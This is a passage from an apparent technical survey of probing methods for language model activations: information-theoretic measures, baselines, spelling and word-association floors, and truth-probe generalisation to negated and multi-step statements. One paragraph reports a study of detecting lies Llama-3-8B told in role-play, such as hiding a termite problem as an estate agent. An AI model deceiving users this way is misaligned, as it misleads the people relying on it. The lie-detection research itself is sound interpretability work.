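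The argument also applies to facts about the world. Anyone with a gazetteer can look up Lima's latitude from its name. An unlimited probe could contain the gazetteer, so even an untrained network would carry full information about the latitude if its activations distinguished "Lima" from every other name. Almost any activation carries the information in this sense, so finding the information there doesn't show what the model has learned.

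Pimentel and colleagues still found comparisons useful. They measured how much BERT's activations reduced uncertainty beyond fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. For English word classes, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. A probe on fastText left 0.39 bits and one on BERT left 0.23, a gain of 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. For types of grammatical link in English, the gain was 12.2%, the largest among the 11 languages. In six languages, including Basque and Turkish, BERT did slightly worse than fastText on word classes. BERT's true mutual information cannot be lower than fastText's, since its activations also identify the word, but the probes had limited data and could not extract all the information.

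Those negative gains show why the definition does not suit most researchers, who have finite probes and datasets and want to learn whether the model has made a fact easier to read than it was in the text. Pimentel and colleagues reach the same conclusion and recommend that future work define ease of extraction rigorously, but they do not attempt it themselves. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* can be read as a rough attempt. Belinkov reports that *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found the control-task criterion almost equivalent to comparing against a baseline such as fastText.

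### Measuring the effort: description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort a probe needs as well as its accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, and only Alice has the labels. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives label y_i the probability p(y_i | x_i), the message costs

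L = −Σ_i log₂ p(y_i | x_i)

A label that the probe predicts with certainty takes no bits to send, and one to which it gives a 50% probability takes one bit. But Bob does not have the probe, so the total must include the bits needed to convey it. Otherwise, a probe that had memorised every label would reduce the message length to zero.

One method, the online code, has Alice send the labels in blocks. Bob trains the same probe as Alice on the labels he has received, and the probe's predictions shorten the next block:

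L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} log₂ p_{θ_i}(labels t_i + 1 to t_{i+1} | their activations)

K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first block, S is the number of blocks and θ_i stands for the probe's weights after training on the first t_i labels. Suppose there are 400 true-or-false statements. The first 100 labels take 100 bits to encode. If the probe then gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 for each of the next 100 statements, those labels take 32 bits. If the probability rises to 0.95 for the last 200, they take 15 bits. The total is 147 bits instead of 400. If the labels were coin tosses, the probe would do no better than chance, and the total would stay at 400 bits or more.

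The other method, the variational code, counts the cost of the weights directly:

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_{θ∼β} Σ_i log₂ p_θ(y_i | x_i)

Alice and Bob agree in advance on a distribution α over plausible weights, and training narrows it to β. The KL term measures how far β is from α, so a probe that needs many precise weights takes more bits to describe. The second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the labels.

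Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the arbitrary labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the online code for the arbitrary labels was still longer, at 302,000 bits against 173,000. On the first layer above the embeddings, the difference was larger, at 515,000 bits against 96,000. The variational method also removes units that the probe does not need. On that same layer, it left hidden layers of 55 and 35 units for the real labels, and 272 and 260 for the arbitrary ones.

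Description length also gave more consistent results than accuracy. Across ten probe designs tested on the word embeddings, accuracy was higher for the arbitrary labels in eight, while description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten. Measuring description length answers the part of the objection about effort, because two sets of activations can contain equal information about a label and still differ greatly in how many examples or weights a probe needs to read it.

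### Usable information

Another reply changes the definition of information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of an encrypted message. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, so the encrypted message carries as much mutual information about the sender's plans as the plain text does. But the encrypted message is nearly useless to anyone with limited computing power.

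Their measure therefore names the predictors that the observer may use, a set V. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average loss any of them can reach:

H_V(Y | X) = inf_{f∈V} E[−log f[x](y)]

The usable information is the reduction in loss from seeing X, where ∅ means seeing nothing:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V includes every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so a computation can create usable information, as decryption does.

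In the Othello example, suppose the four combinations of s (mine or theirs) and t (whose turn it is) are equally likely. If V contains only linear probes, s and t together provide 0 bits about whether the disc is black, because the best linear probe can do no better than give each colour a probability of 50%. If V also contains networks with one hidden layer, s and t provide 1 bit. A network that computed the colour and added it to its activations would raise the information available to linear probes from 0 bits to 1, without adding any mutual information.

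R² is a special case of usable information. Xu and colleagues show that for linear predictions with a fixed, bell-shaped spread of errors, usable information equals R² multiplied by the total variance of the target. The R² of 0.91 for world places in Llama-2 thus estimates how much of the variation in coordinates a linear probe can predict from the activations. It does not measure how much geographical information the activations contain in the unrestricted sense, since the place names would already supply that information.

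Choosing V still requires judgement. Linear probes are convenient, but the later layers of a transformer also contain attention and small networks, so the model may be able to use a fact that a linear probe cannot. But if V is large enough to include a gazetteer, the probe could again be supplying the answer itself.

### Untrained models as a baseline

Probing a model with random weights is a more direct way to find out what training contributed. Such a model still passes on information about which words are present and which are nearby, and a probe can learn to use it.

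Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and replaced everything above them with random matrices. The probe's accuracy on word classes fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%. On types of phrase it fell from 86.4% to 77.6%, and the online code almost doubled, from 570,000 to 1,081,000 bits. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, reset all of GPT-2's weights, including its embeddings, and their multilayer probe's accuracy on word classes fell from 94.0% to 47.9%. Always guessing the most common class scored 12.6%. The two studies differ in more than their embeddings, but "untrained" clearly describes baselines of very different strength. Keeping the trained embeddings isolates the contribution of the later layers, while a full reset tests the whole model.

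Li, Cotterell and Sachan also used the random model to check control tasks. Besides two ordinary probes, they tested a method that trains no classifier. It places trainable vectors before the sentence, leaves the model's weights unchanged and reads the answer from the model's prediction of the next token. The control task gives each word an arbitrary label. The table shows accuracies in percent.

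| Method | Trained GPT-2, word classes | Trained GPT-2, control | Random GPT-2, word classes | Random GPT-2, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable prompt | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Control accuracy fell for all three methods when the model was reset, so it doesn't measure only the probe's capacity. It fell most likely because training makes individual words easier to identify from the activations, and a probe must identify a word before it can recall the word's arbitrary label. The two checks also rank the trainable prompt differently. The prompt has the worst selectivity on the trained model, with a gap of 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe. But it learns the least by itself when judged by its score on the random model, which is barely better than always guessing the most common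 class.

Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing probes on the same activations, and harder to interpret when comparing layers or models. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, which could explain its higher accuracy even if it doesn't represent grammar any better.

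### A selective probe can still read a confound

None of these checks shows which property a probe detects. Suppose a dataset contains true statements such as "Lima is in Peru" and false ones such as "Lima is in Japan". "Lima" appears with "Peru" far more often than with "Japan" in ordinary text. A language model could learn how strongly the two names are associated, and a linear probe could detect that instead of truth.

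Such a probe could pass every test above. It would do well on held-out cities and fail on arbitrary labels. It would need few examples, so its description length would be short, and a linear classifier could use the information. An untrained model would give a much lower score, because it has not learned which names occur together. The probe would be unlikely to have memorised the answers, but "true" and "names that often appear together" would describe what it found equally well. To separate them, researchers need statements for which the two properties disagree, or a baseline that already includes the suspected confound. *Conditional probing* (2021) uses such a baseline and scores only what the activations add to it.

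## How much does the wording of the input already reveal?

A place's name gives clues to its location. Names ending in "-ville" are common in France and the United States, and names beginning with "San" are common in Latin America. A program that learned only such patterns could guess coordinates better than chance, and so could a probe on activations that encoded only the name's spelling. Garg measured how well simple programs predict a fact from the text alone, then how far published probes exceed that score.

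### Floor, ceiling and headroom

The floor is the score that a simple description of the input makes possible, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input makes possible. For a numerical fact T, a simple description O and the full input I, Garg defines

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

headroom = ceiling − floor

Var(T) is the variance of the fact over the whole dataset. E[Var(T | O)] is the average variance that remains among inputs with the same description.

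Suppose a dataset contains four places. Two have names ending in "-ville" and lie at latitudes 40 and 50, and two have names beginning with "San" and lie at latitudes 10 and 20. The variance of all four latitudes is 250. Within each name pattern it is 25, so the floor is 1 − 25/250 = 0.9. The full names distinguish all four places, so the ceiling is 1 and the headroom is 0.1.

The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

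U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe with an R² of 0.92 on these four places has a U of only 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2, despite its high R². U is 0 for a probe that only matches the simple description and 1 for a probe that reaches the ceiling. A probe scores below the floor, making U negative, if the activations have lost some of the information in the description or hold it in a form that the probe cannot read. For facts that fall into categories, accuracy replaces R².

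With real data, Garg has to estimate the floor, and does so by training several standard prediction methods, linear and nonlinear, to predict the fact from the simple description, using the same training examples as the probe. The floor is the test-set score of the method that does best on a validation set. The ceiling is harder to estimate, because nobody can learn the location of every city from a few thousand labelled names. Garg sets it to 1 for all the language-model probes.

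### Places and dates

For Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets, the simple description was a count of every run of two to four characters in the name. "Lima" yields "Li", "im", "ma", "Lim", "ima" and "Lima". On world places this spelling floor was 0.61, and the probe on Llama-2-7B scored 0.88:

U = (0.88 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.27 / 0.39 ≈ 0.7

The probe therefore recovered about 70% of what spelling left unexplained. On places in New York City the floor was 0.33 and the probe scored 0.22:

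U = (0.22 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = −0.11 / 0.67 ≈ −0.16

Garg gives these results for all six datasets, computed from unrounded scores:

| Dataset | Spelling floor | U, 7B | U, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
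| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

The largest model did best on New York, with a score of 0.36, and Gurnee and Tegmark suggested on this basis that larger models may form maps of individual cities. But that score lies within the 95% confidence interval of the spelling floor (0.29 to 0.37). Many of the New York names contain a borough or a number, and a larger model may simply preserve those clues better.

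On the 7B model, the probes for historical figures and for songs, films and books both had an R² of 0.79, but the floor is much higher for historical figures. Spelling predicts their death years fairly well, presumably because personal names belong to particular periods and regions, so much less of that result has to come from the model. The floor for songs, films and books may be low partly because of how Gurnee and Tegmark split the data. They kept all works by one creator on the same side, so a spelling pattern learned from one creator's titles was of little help with another's.

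### Othello without flips

In Othello the input is a list of moves, and the hard part of tracking the board is working out which discs have changed colour. Garg therefore described each square by whether anyone had played there, which player, and how many moves ago. This describes the board as if discs never changed colour. The moves completely determine the real board, so the ceiling of 1 is exact here.

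| Labels | Floor | Linear probe | U | Nonlinear probe | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white/empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Mine/theirs/empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

The linear colour probe is less accurate than a program that records who placed each disc and ignores every flip. The probe's accuracy of 0.74 is well above the chance level of 0.46, but it gives no evidence that the network tracks the game. The floor comes from a nonlinear method, which puts a linear probe at a disadvantage. When the floor is also computed with a linear method, it is 0.76 and U rises to −0.07, so the probe still does no better. The mine/theirs probe is far above either floor, and the difference can only come from information about flips.

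The U of 0.45 for the nonlinear colour probe probably understates the original result. Garg trained on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than Li and colleagues used, and calls the resulting accuracies lower bounds. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes mislabelled only 1.7% of squares. Against a floor of 0.80, that error rate would give a U of about 0.9.

### True and false statements

For a simple description of Marks and Tegmark's statements, Garg counted single words, pairs of neighbouring words and short runs of characters. A classifier trained on these counts was almost useless on most of the datasets. On statements about cities, for example, it was right 46% of the time, where chance is 50%. But on the two datasets that compare numbers, it was right 99% and 97% of the time.

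A linear classifier can learn to judge comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than fifty-four" from their wording alone. It can learn from the labelled examples to give "sixty" a positive weight and the pair "than sixty" a larger negative one. Large first numbers then count towards "true" and large second numbers count against it. A probe that scores 99% on the same dataset therefore adds almost no evidence that the language model represents which comparisons are true.

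Wording cues learned from one dataset are much less useful on another, so transfer between datasets is a better test. The table gives accuracies for the wording classifier and for Marks and Tegmark's published probes on Llama-2 13B and 70B.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both number datasets | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
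| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the last row the wording classifier is always wrong, because "than sixty" makes a "larger than" statement less likely to be true and a "smaller than" statement more likely. The 13B probe is almost as wrong, so it had probably learned the sizes and positions of the numbers instead of truth. Training on both kinds of comparison removes that shortcut, and the probe then works on translations. Garg does not compute U for the last two rows, because a floor far below chance only means that the wording clues reversed between training and testing.

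The first two rows rule out wording as an explanation, but not word association. The wording classifier learns only from the probe's training statements, so it cannot use the fact that "gato" and "cat" often appear in the same texts. Llama-2 was trained on those texts, so a probe that detected word association could still score above the floor.

Results on negated statements are harder to explain this way. The statement that "gato" does not mean "cat" is false, but the two words are just as strongly associated in it. Classifying both ordinary and negated statements correctly therefore requires combining association with the presence of "not". A linear probe cannot combine them itself, for the same reason that it cannot turn "mine" and "theirs" into black and white. The 96 to 99% in the second row suggests that the model has already combined them, either into something like truth or something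 close to it, such as the plausibility of the whole sentence.

### What users give away

Some probes are meant to detect facts about the person talking to a chatbot. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They took the probes' success as evidence that the model forms an internal representation of its user. They used 2,900 to 4,500 synthetic conversations per attribute, in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat played users with a given attribute.

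Chen and colleagues trained "reading" probes on activations taken after a prompt that asks the model about the user, and "control" probes on activations at the end of the user's own message. Garg compares their accuracies with those of a classifier that counts words and character runs in the conversation:

| Attribute | Wording | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
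| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe's accuracy is within the 95% interval of the wording score, and every control probe's accuracy is below the wording score itself. The classifier did about as well when it saw only the user's side of the conversation. When Garg trained it on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 for the three attributes with data from both models, so it had partly learned the style of the model that wrote the text.

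U is unreliable here because the floor leaves so little room for improvement. For education, the control probe is only four points below the floor, but its U is −1.17. The raw comparison is clearer, and it leaves the original question open. The role-playing models were instructed to make the attribute apparent, so the text was bound to reveal it. Llama-2-Chat may well represent its user, but testing this would require conversations whose wording does not reveal the attribute.

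### Measuring what the activations add

Subtracting a baseline score from a probe's score can hide a real contribution. *Conditional probing* gives the example of activations that contain a word's class only when the word is used in an unusual way. Suppose 90% of the words in a text have their usual class. A baseline probe given only the word's identity then scores 90%. A probe on the activations gets the unusual 10% right and can only guess the rest, so it might score 30%. The difference is −60 points, even though the activations contain the information the baseline lacks.

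The remedy is to give the baseline B to both probes and add the activation H to only one of them:

gain = score(B and H together) − score(B alone)

In the example, the two together score 100%, so the gain is 10 points. When the score is log loss, the gain estimates usable information conditional on the baseline. This conditional measure extends the one that Xu and colleagues defined.

*Conditional probing* used this gain to test Hewitt and Liang's explanation for why ELMo's first layer scored higher, with ELMo's word embeddings as the baseline. Under plain subtraction, the first layer provided 0.20 bits about the broad word class and the second 0.16. The conditional gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so the difference between the layers halved. In RoBERTa, word-class information missing from the embeddings also lasted into deeper layers than subtraction had suggested.

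Garg's method differs in using a chosen description of the input as the baseline, instead of another layer of the model, and in using a ceiling to give the gain a scale. The ceiling is most clearly useful in a task that Garg designed so that the best possible score was known. Small transformers received the results of several simulated studies and had to estimate the effect that all of them were measuring. To weight the studies correctly, a model must work out how much the true effect varies between them, which the input does not state. Garg probed for the logarithm of the studies' total weight.

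When Garg moved to noisier studies, the share of headroom recovered stayed at 0.95. The conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, because the noisier results contained less information about the variation between studies. Without a ceiling for comparison, the drop in gain would have looked like a failure of the model.

The two methods agree on Othello. Adding the activations to the record of disc placements lowers the accuracy of a linear colour probe by 0.001 and raises the accuracy of a mine/theirs probe by 0.18.

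### How far a floor can be trusted

The floor depends on the description. Garg tried two poorer descriptions for Othello. One gave only the square's position and the move number, and the other added whether the square was among the last four played. Their floors for the colour labels were 0.62 and 0.66, compared with 0.80 for the full record of placements. The linear colour probe's U falls from 0.33 with the poorest description to −0.30 with the richest. The mine/theirs result falls only from 0.96 to 0.92, which makes it more convincing. Garg recommends choosing the description before looking at any probe scores, and reporting several of increasing richness when no single choice is obvious.

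A better method of predicting from the same text would also raise the floor. Character counts preserve nearly the whole name, so a program with a gazetteer could bring the floor close to 1 and leave the probe no room to score higher. An unlimited probe could do the same. The floor is therefore useful only as a measure of what a limited method can learn from the probe's own training examples. Any part of the probe's score above that floor must come from the model, either from knowledge acquired in training or from computation on the input.

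Assuming a ceiling of 1 has the opposite effect and can make U too low, because several places can share a name and the name alone may not determine the coordinates. If the true ceiling for world places were 0.95, the 7B model's U would be 0.27 / 0.34 = 0.79 instead of 0.7. Since a weak reader raises U and a ceiling of 1 lowers it, Garg treats the values as approximate. The study is also a preprint by one independent researcher, who used AI coding agents for part of the analysis. As a check, Garg re-ran the New York probe on Llama-2-7B and got an R² of 0.218, close to the 0.219 that Gurnee and Tegmark reported.

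An untrained network can provide another baseline. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) fits a linear probe to a transformer's features for street intersections in Manhattan, and the probe predicts the latitude and longitude of held-out intersections with an R² of 0.988. On a randomly initialised copy of the network, the scores are 0.534 and 0.474. The probe can thus explain about half of the variance without any training of the network, and training adds nearly all of the rest. The low scores for New York in Llama-2 therefore do not reflect a limit on what a transformer can represent about a city.

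Estimating a floor introduces further errors. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, studied probes meant to detect whether a model saw certain test questions during training. Such a probe can succeed just because the seen and unseen questions differ as texts, so a natural correction is to subtract the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the text. Braun tested this correction on simulated data in which the model had memorised nothing. A sound test would have raised a false alarm about 5% of the time. This one did so 3% of the time with 96 text features and 99% of the time with 1,200.

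The larger set of features lowered the text classifier's accuracy from 65% to 57%, because the classifier had many more weights to fit from the same number of examples. The probe's apparent advantage grew by the same 8 points. Garg's floors could be too low for the same reason, since character counts also produce a very large number of features. Choosing among several prediction methods on validation data reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

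Braun then designed a different correction, which compares how the probe's accuracy changes across layers with a baseline estimated from texts the model had not seen. On real models, that baseline varied more between random splits than the result it was meant to correct. Once Braun allowed for this, the p-value of the only significant finding rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Braun also points out that any list of text features is finite, so a probe can outperform the listed features without outperforming everything the text reveals.

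It is safer to build a dataset whose wording doesn't reveal the labels than to correct for the wording afterwards. A text classifier separates the two halves of WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia passages split by date, with about 86% accuracy. On a set of questions that researchers had divided at random before training the model, the classifier scored 51%, which is close to chance. Researchers can't randomize facts such as the location of Lima, but they can use the same names in true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark's cities dataset does this, which is why wording didn't help to tell its true statements from its false ones.

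### Geography from word associations

Spelling alone is a weak baseline for a geography probe, because a language model has also learned which words occur near each name. Places in the same region share languages, foods, rulers and weather, so their names appear among similar words. Researchers can test how much geographic information these nearby words provide by using static word embeddings, such as Word2Vec's, which are computed from the words that occur around each word, without a network processing the name in context.

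Researchers found geographic information in such data long before they probed Llama-2. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) recounts that Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities from word co-occurrence in 2009. Later studies used Word2Vec to predict the coordinates, population and economic output of cities and countries. Liétard and colleagues suggested that language models could learn geography from higher-order co-occurrence, which links two names that appear among the same words even if they never appear together.

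Barenholtz then ran the comparison on Gurnee and Tegmark's data, using their split into training and test items. For each name, Barenholtz averaged the static embeddings of its words and trained a ridge regression on the averages. The R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for the coordinates of world places and 0.42 to 0.57 for the death years of historical figures, depending on the embeddings. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes on Llama-2 had reached about 0.9 for places and about 0.8 for death years.

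These scores are no higher than Garg's spelling floors of 0.61 and 0.60, although the two studies used different prediction methods and Barenholtz left out names whose words had no embedding. Spelling and word association provide partly different clues, so a floor that combined them would probably be higher than either, and the share of headroom credited to Llama-2 would be smaller.

Averaging words treats "Dallas" in Texas and Dallas County in Iowa as nearly the same, so Barenholtz also used Wikipedia2Vec. It gives each Wikipedia article its own vector, a list of numbers based on the words around links to the article and on the articles it is linked with. These vectors closed most of the remaining gap. For the 89% of places and 63% of people that had a vector, they matched Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on death years. The comparison favours Wikipedia2Vec in one respect, because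 it starts with the right article, while a language model has to identify the place or person from the name.

To see where the language models still did better, Barenholtz compared every method with a rule that is given each place's true country and predicts the average position of that country's training places. A separate measure removed the country averages and tested whether a probe put places in the right order within a country. The language models were better mostly at choosing the right country, or the right century for people. All the methods ordered items poorly within countries and centuries. Word associations should produce this pattern, because places in one country share much of their vocabulary, whereas a detailed map should allow better ordering.

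The result makes a high R² weaker evidence that Llama-2 has a map, but it does not show that Llama-2 lacks one. A model trained only on text has to learn geography from the way words occur together, so we would expect to find geography in those patterns whether or not the model organises it further. Static embeddings also differ from Llama-2 in their training text and the length of their vectors, and Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison cannot separate these differences from the effect of processing a name in context.

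### Word features behind a probe

Researchers often try to remove verbal clues when they build a dataset. Barenholtz tested one such attempt, a set of short stories about twelve emotions written by a language model that was told never to name the emotion or use a synonym. Static embeddings still distinguished each emotion from the other eleven with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. Stories about grief have other words in common even if they never use the word "grief".

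Another approach is to look inside the model for what produces the probe's score. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) replaced the MLPs of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, with a substitute trained to produce nearly the same output from a small number of active units, called features. They could then trace which features, at which layers, contributed to a probe's score on a given text, and look up other texts that activate the same features.

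Palit and colleagues trained one of their probes to detect toxic language, using toxic sentences paired with polite versions of the same content so that the topic could not reveal the label. The probe was 90% accurate at layer 22, but two features from the first layer carried most of the signal. One responds to insults about a person's mental capacity and the other to expletives and slurs. Each was active in about half of the 100 texts they analysed. When either was active, the predicted score moved by more than 17 points, enough to change the probe's classification.

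Pairing the sentences controlled for topic, but the polite versions differed from the toxic ones in lacking the offensive words. Those words are part of what makes language toxic, so the probe has learned something relevant. It could still fail when vocabulary doesn't match intent, for instance on a politely worded threat or a report that quotes a slur.

The probe for truth gave a less clear result. Palit and colleagues trained it on a mixture of Marks and Tegmark's cities, their Spanish–English translations and a set of altered facts, and it was 88% accurate at layer 14. Its most informative features indicated falsehood. One of them responds to the names of cities, countries and regions, and they interpret it as sensitive to mismatches such as "The capital of France is Berlin". But true statements about cities also contain place names, so a feature that responded to any place name could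 not distinguish true statements from false ones. Either the feature is more specific than the examples suggest, or mixing the datasets made place names predictive of the label. The analysis records only whether a feature was active, not how strongly. Palit and colleagues also caution that the substitute network can merge or miss features that the original model uses.

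## Do truth probes work on new kinds of statement?

A truth probe may have learned only a property that accompanies truth in its training examples, such as how often two names appear together. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare the problem to a classifier trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, which can succeed by recognising grass and then mistake a cow on sand for a camel. Researchers can only train truth probes on statements that people can label without dispute, and most of these are short, affirmative and easy to look up. On such statements, a probe that detects "true and contains no negation" or "true and written in the style of Wikipedia" would score as well as one that detects truth. Researchers therefore test the probe on a different kind of statement, where these properties do not coincide.

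### Negated statements

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell built an influential early truth probe, a small neural network that took the activations of Facebook's OPT-6.7B model as input. They collected 6,084 statements about six subjects, including animals, companies and chemical elements, then trained the probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth. It did well on subjects it had not been trained on, but nearly all the statements were affirmative.

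Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probe for a Llama model with 33 billion parameters and tested it on negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracies over three late layers.

| Training statements | Test statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, other subjects | Scientific facts | 81–83% |
| Affirmative, other subjects | Negated scientific facts | 37–41% |
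| Affirmative, all subjects, and negated statements about companies | Negated scientific facts | 53–60% |

About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would score about 50%, and the probes in the second row did worse. A probe that ignored "doesn't" would give each negated statement the same answer as the original, so if it scored 82% on the originals, it would score 18% on the negations. The actual scores lie between that and chance. In the third row, the training data included affirmative statements on the subject being tested and 550 negated sentences, but the probes still did little better than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in even slightly different statements.

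### Two directions for truth

Marks and Tegmark got better results by training on affirmative and negated statements together. Their success left open whether the model has one truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate, or a different one for each kind of sentence. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that two directions explain most of the pattern. They took activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B for statements on six topics, each with a negated version, and approximated every activation as

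â = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the dataset, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions by least squares.

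Suppose μ is zero, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2). A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns weights proportional to (1, 2), because true and false affirmative statements differ along that direction.

| Statement | τ | p | Activation | Score with weights (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima is in Peru | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Lima is in Japan | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Lima is not in Peru | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 |
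| Lima is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 |

The probe ranks the two affirmative statements correctly and the two negated ones in the wrong order. Weights of (1, 0) would rank both pairs correctly. Training a probe on all four statements would produce those weights, because the second number doesn't predict truth across all four. That number is positive whenever the city belongs to the country named, with or without "not". For these statements, t_P therefore behaves like the association between names that could also explain a truth probe's success on affirmative sentences.

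On the real activations, t_G separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. On topics left out of training, the AUROC of t_P was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. An AUROC of 0 means that the probe ranks every false statement above every true one, so the information is there with its sign reversed.

Bürger and colleagues then built a classifier on t_G and tested it on lies that Llama-3-8B told in role-play, for example as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. It separated 49 clear lies from 55 truthful replies with 94% accuracy, compared with 79% for an ordinary logistic probe. They also found signs of narrower truth directions. After they removed t_G and t_P from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. They claim only that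 truth occupies at least two dimensions.

### The same probe at different layers

Whether a truth probe works on negated statements can depend on the layer it is trained on. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained a separate linear probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on new statements of that form from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers handled negation well.

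Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each of the two directions explains. At layer 7, t_P explains about 38% and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, each explains about 33%, and by layer 16 t_G explains more than t_P.

These shares account for the reversal. If the two directions are at right angles, a probe trained on affirmative statements gives a negated statement a score of

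τ × (‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

and the variance that a direction explains is proportional to its squared length. At layer 7 the bracket is negative, so the ranking is backwards. At layer 12 it is about zero, so the probe cannot rank negated statements at all, which is what Bürger and colleagues saw. In later layers it is positive. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing and not a universal property. A researcher who looked only at accuracy on affirmative statements would have no reason to prefer layer 20 to layer 7.

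### From one fact to several steps

Poulis and colleagues also made the statements harder, while keeping to facts about the locations of cities or to simple arithmetic.

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Two facts | A sentence stating both that Paris is in France and that Dortmund is in Germany |
| Counting, two cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." |
| Counting, five cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." |
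| Counting, six cities | The same with two countries at once |
| Arithmetic, one to three operations | 37 + 15 = 52; (37 + 15) − 4 = 48; (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

At layer 25, a probe trained on single facts worked well on negated facts, pairs of facts and the two-city lists, but much worse on longer lists. A probe trained on the two-city lists reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city lists, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city lists themselves. For probes trained and tested on the same task, AUROC fell from about 1.0 with two cities to about 0.8 with three, and adding a fourth and fifth city made little further difference. Poulis and colleagues suspect that the model can check two cities directly, as it would check two separate facts, but has to count when there are three.

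Probes show a similar decline on arithmetic. They can tell whether a one-operation sum is true only in later layers, and a probe trained on one-operation sums does worse on sums with two operations and worse still on sums with three. Training on two operations does not help much, since the probe stays below 0.65 on three. The limit on counting also appeared in three other Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

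Poulis and colleagues argue that the probes' failure to transfer to five cities is not due to the model's inability to do the task, because a probe trained on that task can decode the answer. But with an AUROC of 0.82, that probe still ranks a false statement above a true one about 18% of the time, and they did not check whether the model itself could answer the questions. If the model has not finished counting by the last token, its activations there do not contain a definite answer for any probe to decode. The harder statements are also longer, and length could affect the probes independently of the number of steps.

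### Instructions and context

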